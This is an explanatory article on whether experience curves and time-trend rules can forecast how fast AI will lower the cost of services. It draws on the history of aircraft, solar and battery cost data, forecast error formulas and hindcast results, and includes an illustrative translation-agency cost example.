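# Can experience curves forecast how quickly AI will lower the cost of services?

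## What an experience curve is and what it would have to predict

An experience curve is a statistical rule that the cost of making a unit of something falls by about the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Engineers found the pattern in aircraft factories between the world wars, and forecasters have since applied it to solar panels, batteries and computer chips. It appeals to forecasters partly because it requires only past costs, past production and a guess about future production.

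To forecast the price of a service that uses AI, a forecaster has to know both whether the cost of running AI follows an experience curve and how much of the service's price that cost makes up. Customers pay for a translated contract or a resolved complaint, not for units of computation, and in many services most of that money still goes to people.

### From aircraft to solar panels

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the rule in 1936 in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence, using logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points lay close to a straight line. Wright had started the work in 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis (Colasuonno, 1967). Others had probably noticed the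 pattern too. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) traces the idea in military procurement to at least a decade before Wright's article.

His evidence was thin by later standards. One of his data series ended before the 150th airplane and another before the 40th, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. His rule described the average cost of all the airplanes built so far. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first ten units cost an average of $100 each, the first twenty $90 and the first forty $81. J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War aircraft data, applied the same percentage rule to the cost of the latest unit instead. Energy analysts plot current prices, which is closer to Crawford's method.

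Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes the pattern in aircraft production, where the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. A standard fit gives a 27.9% fall in labour hours per doubling of cumulative output, though Mishina warns that this estimate is biased.

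Wright assumed no major design changes during construction, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses that he considered only improvements in manufacturing the same airplane, not gains from a new design. AI does not fit that assumption well, because developers keep replacing one model with another. Hirschmann reports that when aircraft plants introduced a new model, labour per plane returned to where it had begun for the previous type, and the curve started again. A new AI model can instead match its predecessor at a lower running cost from the first day, a kind of progress that Wright's data did not include.

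The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, extended the claim from labour hours to all costs. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the firm's founder, Henderson, dates the name "experience curve" to 1966, when BCG compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. Some inflation-adjusted prices had fallen by about 25% with each doubling of that volume. BCG later gave 20 to 30% as the typical range. Henderson also asserted that anyone could observe the effect in any business and any cost element, and that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". A forecaster should distrust that last remark, because if every exception counts as bad management, no cost record could disprove the rule.

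Governments took up experience curves in energy policy because they wanted to know how much support a young technology would need before it could compete. The International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) reports that solar module prices fell 18% per doubling of cumulative sales between 1976 and 1992. It also presents 108 cases from manufacturing firms, in which costs fell by an average of 18% per doubling, but individual results ranged from a fall of about 45% to a rise of 7 or 8%. For Danish wind turbines, the fall was only 4%. A forecast that applies the average to a new product could therefore be far off.

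### The formula, and a rival that looks the same

In symbols, the curve is

cost = a × X^(−b)

where X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a positive number that sets how steep the decline is. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^(−b), however large X already was. The learning rate, meaning the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). Many older papers give 2^(−b) itself and call it the progress ratio, so their "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%.

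The IEA's solar curve starts at $32 per watt after one megawatt of cumulative sales and has an exponent b of 0.29. By 1992 the industry had sold 340 megawatts, so the curve gives a price of 32 × 340^(−0.29), or $5.90 per watt, which was the actual price that year.

At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings of cumulative production reduce cost to about 11% of its starting level (0.8^10). Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, so a product with a thousand units made so far has to reach about a million, and one with a million has to reach about a billion. New products fall in cost quickly partly because they need fewer additional units to double their cumulative production.

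The formula does not include time. The fall to 11% takes ten years if cumulative production doubles every year, but 50 years if each doubling takes five. Forecasting *how quickly* a cost will fall therefore requires a separate forecast of production.

A rival rule, the time trend, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. It is also called generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) expresses the rule as p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt), where μ is the yearly rate of change and is negative when cost is falling. According to the paper, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

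The two rules are easy to confuse because they make the same predictions when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. If cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year, and a time trend fits the record equally well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show that, in general, under constant growth the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost equals the growth rate of cumulative production times b, so no test on the data can separate the rules. They compiled records for 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production mostly grew along a fairly smooth exponential path.

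The two forecasts diverge once growth changes. If the doubling time in the same example shortens from two years to six months, there will be four doublings over the next two years. The experience curve then puts cost at 41% of its present level, while the time trend still puts it at 80%. If production stalls instead, the experience curve becomes nearly flat, while the time trend keeps falling. For a technology whose use is growing very fast but might not keep doing so, the choice between the two rules can matter more than the exact learning rate.

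### Why the cost falls

Wright's own explanations were that workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, machine setup time was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that this is almost exactly Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, and Smith was explaining the advantages of *scale*, of making many pins a day, rather than of having made many pins in the past. Thompson judges that only one of Wright's explanations unambiguously involves an organisation learning, while the others fit economies of scale just as well.

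Statistical analysis can seldom show whether cumulative output or annual output lowers cost. Cumulative output is the sum of each year's output, so in a growing industry both rise as cost falls, and a regression has trouble separating their effects.

Research may also explain falling costs. Jamasb (2007) compared electricity technologies using curves with separate terms for research and deployment, and generally found higher learning rates for research. Inputs can also get cheaper for reasons unrelated to the product. Causation can run the other way too, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge, because people buy more when a price falls, which raises cumulative production. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that the data cannot separate learning from technical progress that comes from outside, so estimates of learning tend to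 be too high.

One way to separate the causes is to break down the product's cost. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, uses a cost model for solar modules to calculate how much each changing variable contributed, then connects those changes to broader causes. As MIT News describes the work, better production processes reduced the number of defective cells, which counts as learning by doing, while research and larger factories are separate categories. This kind of analysis requires detailed engineering data. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is compatible with any mixture of causes, and Henderson himself conceded that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

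If practice lowers the cost of AI, each task that AI performs helps make the next one cheaper, and a surge in use makes the cost fall faster. If the gains come from research and better chips instead, the cost may fall regardless of how much AI is used, with use rising mainly because prices fell.

Hirschmann found a learning rate of about 20% when assembly by people made up three quarters of the direct labour on an airframe and machine work the rest. The rate was 15% with an even split and about 10% when machine work made up three quarters. He reasoned that only people learn. On that reasoning, running AI models should get cheaper only slowly as volume grows, because it involves hardly any hands-on labour. But integrated circuits are also made by machines, and the IEA book cites a learning rate of 28% for them, though it suggests that miniaturisation accounts for part of it.

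### What an AI user pays for

A developer pays a largely fixed cost to train a model, which means using very large amounts of data to adjust the numbers inside it until it performs well. Running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference. Every request uses specialised chips, so the cost of inference grows with each customer served.

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. In English a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a 6,000-word contract is about 8,000 tokens. Businesses that build services on a model usually pay its provider per million tokens, at one rate for input and a higher rate for output. (The model can process input in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time.) Many models also work through intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers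 generally charge for those tokens even when the customer never sees them. Most individual users instead pay a flat subscription or nothing.

Wright's rule concerns cost, not price, and outsiders rarely know what a token costs the provider. The provider may be selling at a loss to win customers or at a wide margin to recover the expense of training. Cumulative production is also harder to define for AI than for Wright's airplanes. It might mean tokens processed or tasks completed, and the two can grow at very different rates.

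### Token price, task cost and service price

The price of a token, the cost per finished task and the price of a service are different quantities. Claims that AI is making a service cheaper are often based on token prices. The cost per finished task covers everything needed to get one acceptable result, including failed attempts and checking. The service price is what the customer pays, which also has to cover the business's other costs and its profit.

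Suppose an agency translates commercial contracts. The figures here are invented, and they set AI's share of the cost high. The agency runs each contract through a model several times to draft the translation, check the terminology and compare the result with the original, repeating any step that fails. This uses a million tokens at $10 per million. A legal translator then spends four hours checking the result, at $60 an hour. Project handling, insurance, office costs and profit add $150. Now suppose the token price falls tenfold and nothing else changes.

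| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token price, per million | $10 | $1 |
| AI charge for one contract | $10 | $1 |
| Legal translator's check | $240 | $240 |
| **Cost per finished task** | **$250** | **$241** |
| Other costs and profit | $150 | $150 |
| **Price to the customer** | **$400** | **$391** |

The token price has dropped by 90%, but the cost per finished task has dropped by less than 4%. The customer's bill has dropped by a little over 2%, or by less if the agency keeps any of the saving.

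A better model would cut costs far more here than a cheaper one. If the drafts improved so much that the translator needed one hour instead of four, the cost per finished task would fall to $70 even at the old token price, and the customer could pay $220. Cheap tokens might help achieve this, since the agency could use ten times as many on extra checks, keep its AI bill at $10 and save some of the translator's time. A chart of token prices would not show this saving, and neither would a calculation that held the number of tokens per contract fixed.

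Whether customers see a saving also depends on competition, and prices can fall later than costs. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed*, from the Boston Consulting Group's Perspectives series, describes two common patterns. Prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits moved in parallel with costs. Prices of gas ranges and the plastic PVC stayed nearly constant for a time, then began to fall much more steeply. A forecaster who correctly predicted the cost of a gas range could still have misjudged the timing of its price drop by years.

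Boeing's bombers had a similar gap between labour and price. Direct labour per airframe fell by 89% between September 1941 and August 1944. The government paid $242,200 for the first B-17E and $144,824 for the last B-17G, a drop of about 40%. The later airplane was better, which accounts for some of the difference, but Mishina also notes that materials made up most of an airplane's total cost.

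## Fitting a curve and putting an error range on the forecast

Forecasters usually extend an experience curve as a single line, which doesn't show how far the actual cost might differ from the forecast. Farmer and Lafond worked out an error range for the time trend, and Lafond and colleagues then did the same for the experience curve. The calculation is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research.

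### From yearly changes to a forecast

The procedure has five steps, and the two rules share most of them.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each year's cost, after adjusting for inflation. Equal percentage changes then become equal steps.
2. Subtract each year's logarithm from the next year's. A record of 41 years gives 40 yearly changes. For an experience curve, do the same with cumulative production.
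3. Estimate the slope. For the time trend, this is the average yearly change, μ. For the experience curve, multiply each year's cost change by that year's change in cumulative production, add up the results and divide by the sum of the squared production changes. Reversing the sign gives the exponent b.
4. Measure the noise, K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around what the slope predicts.
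5. Project forward from the latest cost. The time trend adds μ for every year ahead. The experience curve subtracts b times the expected rise in the logarithm of cumulative production. Then convert back from logarithms.

When the yearly changes are averaged, every cost except the first and last cancels out, so the years in between affect only the estimate of the noise. A forecaster whose record starts in an unusually expensive year will therefore estimate too steep a decline, however many years of data follow.

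The more familiar approach is to fit a line through the costs themselves, which means assuming that every departure from the line is temporary. If this year's price is 20% above the line, the forecast for next year drops back to the line. Apart from any error in the slope, the error range is also as wide for next year as for twenty years from now, which is hard to believe. A forecast built from yearly changes starts at this year's actual price. Surprises then accumulate, because a bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year unless a good one offsets it. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts built from yearly changes were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

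Fitting levels can also suggest a relationship that does not exist. If one quantity rises steadily while another falls steadily, plotting one against the other gives a neat line even when the two are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues saw a warning sign of this in about half of their technologies when they fitted levels. They concede that fitting changes instead does not solve the problem well. Their experience curve has no separate term for time, so if cumulative production grows by nearly the same percentage every year, b includes any trend in cost, even one that production did not cause.

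An experience curve also requires an estimate of everything produced before the records begin. Lafond and colleagues assume that output had always grown at the average rate in the data, so earlier production equals the first recorded year's output divided by that growth rate. If output in that first year was 1,000 units, earlier production would be 4,000 units at 25% annual growth and 50,000 units at 2%.

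For solar modules the correction is less than a megawatt, but for old, slow-growing products it can largely determine the result. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, and its fitted exponent is about 2.6, a learning rate of 83%. (The milk data track a measure of performance instead of cost.) At its estimated growth rate, cumulative milk production takes about a century to double, so even this high learning rate implies slow improvement.

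### How wide the range should be

For the time trend, the variance of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, is

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the noise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate of the slope.

The first term, K²τ, reflects future surprises. Each year brings a new one, and the variances of independent surprises add. This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true slope exactly.

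The second term, K²τ²/m, reflects error in the slope itself. The slope is estimated as the average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast adds the same slope error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Slope error contributes less to the total than future surprises when τ is smaller than m, and more when τ is larger.

Lafond and colleagues' solar record covers 41 years, so m is 40. The average yearly log change is −0.121, a fall of about 11% a year, and K is 0.153. Ten years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

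- The median price is e^(−0.121 × 10), or 0.30 of the starting price.
- The variance is 0.153² × (10 + 100/40), or 0.293, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.54.
- A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, and e^(1.96 × 0.54) is about 2.9.

A module that costs $1 today would therefore have a median forecast of 30 cents and a 95% range from about 10 cents to 86 cents. The range extends further above the median than below it because it is symmetrical in the logarithm of the price. For the same reason, the mean of the possible prices, about 35 cents, is higher than the median. Budgeting may require the mean, but Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because uncertainty about the slope makes the mean grow without limit at very long horizons.

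A shorter record would make the range much wider. With the same noise but only five past changes, the terms in the brackets would be 10 and 20 instead of 10 and 2.5, and the range would be a factor of about 5 either way. Even that is too narrow, because five changes also give a poor estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which gives extreme errors more weight than the normal distribution does. This raises the factor to about 10. Forecasts of AI prices based on a few years of data have the same problem.

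Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be noisier. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the noise, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. K would typically be about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year. They knew of no prior reason to expect this, but suggested that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investing in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return. A very steep decline with very little noise would be unusual, so a forecaster who finds one in a short record should suspect that the noise estimate is too low.

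### When one good year follows another

The formula above treats each year's surprise as independent of the last. In the data, surprises tend to persist (autocorrelation), so an unexpectedly good year often follows another. Part of this may be an artefact of the records, which often give an average cost for the whole year. Averaging makes neighbouring years look more alike.

Farmer and Lafond model each year's surprise as a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The variance becomes

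variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

For long records and distant horizons, a good approximation is to multiply the simple variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

Most records are too short to give a reliable θ for each technology, so both papers use one value for all of them. Lafond and colleagues averaged the individual estimates and got 0.23 for the time trend and 0.19 for the experience curve. Farmer and Lafond's own average was close to that, at 0.25, but they needed 0.63 to match the size of the errors that their test forecasts actually made. For the solar example, the choice has these effects:

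| θ | Factor either way | 95% range, as a share of today's price | Chance that the price has not fallen in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2.9 | 10% to 86% | 1.3% |
| 0.23 | 3.5 | 9% to 104% | 2.9% |
| 0.63 | 4.2 | 7% to 124% | 4.8% |

The median is 30% in every row, but with either correction the range includes solar modules getting no cheaper in a decade. In their own solar forecast, which used data up to 2013 and a θ of 0.63, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

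The higher value seems safer. The distribution of errors passed Farmer and Lafond's statistical test with 0.63 but failed it with 0.25. However, they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, and it may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as slopes that change over time. That is acceptable for a forecaster who mainly wants a range that is wide enough.

### What the hindcasts found

A hindcast tests a method by making a forecast using only data up to some past date, then comparing it with what followed. Lafond and colleagues took every run of six consecutive years in the records of 51 technologies, fitted both rules to the five yearly changes in each run, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. To compare the rules, they divided each error by the noise in the corresponding six years, so that they could pool errors for memory chips, whose prices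 swing widely, with errors for milk, whose prices are steadier.

The time trend and the experience curve usually erred in the same direction and by about the same amount. The experience curve was slightly more accurate overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. But Lafond and colleagues gave it the production figures for the years it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have. A forecaster who had to guess future production could easily lose this small gain in accuracy.

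Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts using only the time trend. The errors grew with the forecast horizon and shrank as the fitting window lengthened from four changes to sixteen, both roughly as the formula predicts. The improvement with longer windows suggests that slopes are fairly stable and that a forecaster should use the longest record available. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

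The choice of technologies probably makes both rules look better than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil. Someone forecasting partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The error ranges therefore describe technologies whose costs kept falling, and a forecaster who is unsure whether a new product will do the same should use a wider range. Many of the records come from a book on chemicals and other products that BCG published in 1972, and none tracks a service that consists mostly of people's work.

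### Sahal's identity

The two rules nearly tie because, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, they coincide when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. The logarithm of cost then falls each year by b times that rate.

In the solar data, the fitted exponent is 0.380, equivalent to a learning rate of 23%, and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by an average of 0.318 a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, which equals the average yearly fall in log cost. For transistors, the product is 0.494 and the measured fall is 0.498. The match is worse for wind turbines, with a product of 0.025 and a measured fall of 0.038, and their cumulative production grew much less evenly.

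Erratic yearly output doesn't disturb this result much, because one bad year makes little difference to a cumulative total that includes decades of production. In the record for primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for output but only 0.040 for cumulative output.

When cumulative production grows smoothly, cost is easier to forecast, but it is harder to tell what causes it to fall. Lafond and colleagues show that uneven growth would give a more precise estimate of the experience exponent b, because the forecaster could see whether cost fell faster in years when production surged. Most of the technologies they studied had few such years.

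### When the choice of rule matters

If production is likely to keep growing as it has, the time trend is simpler than the experience curve and almost as accurate, and it requires no forecast of production. The two give different forecasts when production growth changes.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast the cost of solar electricity using both a time trend and an experience curve. At their current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The time trend doesn't account for this slowdown and gives a median cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. The experience curve gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios, which is up to nearly twice as much. Baumgärtner and Farmer still consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty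 in either forecast.

They also call the choice of method an open question and acknowledge that some researchers strongly disagree with them and prefer the time trend. Funk and Magee, whom Lafond and colleagues also cite, found that some technologies improved significantly while hardly any production experience accumulated, which an experience curve cannot explain.

A change in growth also affects the error range of the experience curve. The slope-error term, τ²/m, has to be multiplied by roughly the square of the ratio of future to past growth in cumulative production. If growth doubles, the term quadruples, from 2.5 to 10 in the solar example. This is because an error in b shifts the forecast further when the forecast covers more doublings.

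Even this larger range assumes that the forecaster knows future production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts production with an S-curve, in which growth is fast at first and later levels off. Its 90% range for solar generation in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread. If cumulative production had the same spread, an exponent of 0.38 would produce a nearly threefold spread in cost, before adding the noise discussed above.

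The choice also matters to governments and firms that hope to make a product cheaper by buying more of it. That strategy works only if experience itself lowers the cost, and forecasting accuracy cannot show whether it does.

### Reverse causation and the wartime study

Reverse causation, in which falling prices raise production, can produce a convincing experience curve by itself. Suppose that research lowers a product's cost by about 10% a year regardless of how much is produced, and that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%. Sales and cumulative production then grow by about 20% a year. A chart of log cost against log cumulative production shows a straight line with an exponent of 0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29%. But research caused the whole decline, so a government could not lower the cost by buying extra units.

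This example is a special case of a model by Nordhaus, in which the slope of a fitted experience curve combines the true effect of experience with the effects of time, demand growth and buyers' response to price. Adding a separate term for time to the regression seldom helps. When cumulative production grows smoothly, it is nearly indistinguishable from time, so small changes in the data can change how much of the fall in cost the regression attributes to each.

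Separating them requires a period when production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to price. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War. Battlefield needs largely determined what the government ordered, and output rose steeply before levelling off and falling. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, but labour hours per car kept falling.

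They assembled three sets of data. The first contains 152 monthly series on labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains ten indices of contract prices. Wartime output did not grow exponentially, so they could not estimate earlier production from the first year's output. For aircraft, they estimated that the country had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed that each model's earlier experience equalled 20% of its wartime total.

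They then related changes in cost to changes in cumulative production, with and without a separate time trend. Converted into learning rates, the results are:

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

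On average, experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also describes their contributions as roughly similar. The middle columns suggest that buying more lowers costs by less than an ordinary experience curve implies. Fitted to the contract prices, such a curve gives a 12% saving from each doubling of cumulative production, but the estimate that allows for time is 7%.

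The evidence is firmest for labour hours. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each series its own time trend, the labour-hour results hardly changed. The estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, but the estimate was so uncertain that the original figure remained possible. Changing the assumptions about pre-war production often increased the share attributed to time, though it stayed below about 70% within plausible limits. Products also differed widely. Mishina found that productivity at the Boeing bomber plant stopped growing when production slowed, and rejected cumulative output as the cause. That result did not hold across the larger dataset.

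The wartime estimates do not show what caused either effect. Monthly data on research spending for each product were not available, so research could account for part of both. The factories also mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, so the equal split may not apply to products whose designs keep changing, such as AI models.

A rough example shows how much the split between experience and time matters. If solar's cumulative production grows half as fast over the next ten years as it did in the 41-year record, the experience curve gives a median price of 55% of today's, the time trend still gives 30%, and a rule that weights experience and time equally gives 40%. All three are within the time trend's uncorrected 95% range of 10% to 86%. The experience curve's median would fall outside that range only if growth dropped to about an eighth of its past rate.

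## How well such forecasts did for solar, batteries and semiconductors

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports an early large hindcast, which tested six forecasting rules on records for 62 technologies. The experience curve gave the best forecasts of the six, which also included the time trend. In the later tests by Lafond and colleagues, its lead had almost disappeared. Researchers who run hindcasts already know which technologies succeeded, so forecasts published in advance are a harder test.

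### The solar forecast to 2025

Lafond and colleagues forecast solar module prices up to 2025. They used a learning rate of 23% and assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate of about 37% a year. The resulting median price falls by 11.4% a year. They acknowledged that most experts expected solar deployment to slow.

At the rate forecast in the paper, published in 2017, the price would fall to 38% of its 2017 level after eight years, and the paper's error formula gives a 95% range of 14% to 106%. The global average module price has fallen by 75% since 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. If that covers the eight years to 2025, the price ended at 25% of its 2017 level, about a third below the median forecast. That is well within the range, but the range is so wide that few outcomes would fall outside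 it.

The median was also close partly by luck, because deployment grew more slowly than the forecast assumed. Installed capacity was 579 gigawatts in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. It grew by about 27% a year to reach 2,393 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in the International Renewable Energy Agency report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. The table shows what the same experience curve would have given if the forecaster had known this growth rate and applied it to all eight years.

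| | Module price in 2025, as a share of the 2017 price |
|---|---|
| Median, with production growing 37% a year as assumed | 38% |
| Median, with production growing 27% a year | 49% |
| Actual price | 25% |

With the better production figure, the experience curve's median forecast is nearly twice the actual price. A time trend ignores production, so it would have stayed at 38% and done better.

Some of the extra fall in price probably came from shrinking margins rather than lower costs. Dardour and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers had too much capacity and often sold modules close to or below the cost of making them. Prices in Europe then rose by 5 to 14% in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster who treats AI providers' prices as their costs could likewise mistake thinner margins for a fall in cost.

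The result also depends on which module the forecaster counts. Our World in Data gives an average price of 38 cents per watt in 2019. At the forecast rate, that would fall to about 23 cents in 2025, after allowing for inflation. In Europe in 2025, high-efficiency modules sold for 15 cents, while bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, sold for 27 cents. The long price record, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), combines three sources, and its prices from 2010 onward are for modules sold in Europe.

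The cost of solar electricity has recently diverged from the cost of solar modules. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of solar electricity over a plant's lifetime at $43 per megawatt-hour in 2023 and 2024, and $44 in 2025. Building a large solar plant became 6% cheaper in 2025, but higher financing costs in China offset the saving. Modules and inverters (which convert the panels' output for the grid) now make up only about 35% of the cost of building a plant in the countries they examined, so even a correct forecast of module costs is of little use for predicting the cost of electricity.

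### Energy models and their cost floors

Climate policy has long relied on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections, made by nine teams using these models, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

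These differences compound. Dardour and colleagues record that the average cost of large solar plants fell from $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 to $1,069 in 2020. A yearly fall of 2.6% would have brought it to about $4,150 by 2020, and a yearly fall of 6% to about $2,900.

Many of these models contain experience curves, in which more deployment makes solar cheaper. Because cheaper solar also leads to more deployment, an unrestricted curve can make solar spread faster in the model than anyone could build it. Modellers therefore limit how fast deployment can grow, or set a floor on the cost. Way and colleagues show that actual solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and they know of no empirical evidence for using such floors. A forecast made in 2010 with a plain experience curve came much closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any model projection from that time.

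The modellers called their results projections and did not intend them as forecasts, and their models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. But *Clean technology cost projections* notes that recent studies still find many projections for solar and batteries too pessimistic. Anyone who sets a floor on the cost of an AI service should be able to name the cost that will remain, such as an hour of a translator's time, rather than choose a number that seems low enough.

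### Curves against experts

Forecasters can also ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared structured expert surveys with four statistical methods, some based on cumulative deployment and others on time. For six energy technologies with both survey results and observed costs, they made forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The longest forecast covered ten years.

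The statistical methods did better. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which quotes all four researchers, reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow, and the researchers say future surveys need to reduce this overconfidence.

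Both approaches produced median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policy support and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because the same subsidies and enthusiasm for clean energy affected all six technologies. Diaz Anadon, the senior researcher, makes a similar point about the short period and the correlated technologies. It would be a mistake to lower an AI cost forecast because energy forecasts were too high.

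Way and colleagues made their own cost forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They first ran hindcasts, using actual deployment as an input, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, though the ranges were wide enough to allow for this. Assuming a fast move away from fossil fuels, their 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

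Their data ended in 2020, so five years of their forecasts can now be checked against actual costs. Solar electricity had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, and their forecasts begin by extending such trends. Continuing that decline from the $61 per megawatt-hour that Dardour and colleagues record for 2020 would have given $36 in 2025. The actual cost was $44, about a fifth higher. That is a small miss over five years, but all of the decline came before 2024. Storage costs have fallen much faster, with the installed cost of large four-hour battery systems dropping by close to 30% in 2025 alone. Baumgärtner and Farmer's more recent medians of $12 to $15 for solar in 2050 are still within the original range, mostly because that range is so wide.

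The energy forecasts also depend on choices other than the learning rate. A forecaster has to decide whether to combine experience from all versions of a product, in all countries. For electrolysers, *The structure of technological learning* finds that different reasonable answers give materially different cost forecasts even when the learning rate is the same. Forecasters of AI costs face the same choice. If competing developers quickly copy each other's methods, their production belongs in one total, but if each keeps its methods secret, every developer has its own curve and a shorter history.

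### Batteries

BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports the research firm's annual price survey. The average price in 2025 was a record low of $108 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. McKerracher, the firm's head of clean transport, gives the 2010 price as $1,474, so prices fell by an average of about 16% a year.

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric trucks, finds a learning rate of 28% for battery packs, with an almost perfect fit to the data, and production growth of 60% a year. Together these imply that prices fall by 20% a year, faster than the 16% in the survey. If cumulative production grew by 60% a year from 2010 to 2025, the survey prices would correspond to a learning rate of about 23%. Both rates fit a steep decline well, but after ten doublings of cumulative production, the price would be 3.7%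 of its starting level at a 28% learning rate and 7.3% at a 23% rate.

Experts also did poorly on batteries. The truck study cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs had roughly reached that level by 2024, at $115. The study's own forecast for 2050 is $27. At a learning rate of 28%, the price would fall from $115 to $27 in fewer than five doublings. With 60% annual growth, that would happen in the early 2030s. The 2050 date therefore makes sense only if production growth slows sharply, and the forecast depends at least as much on when it slows as on the learning rate.

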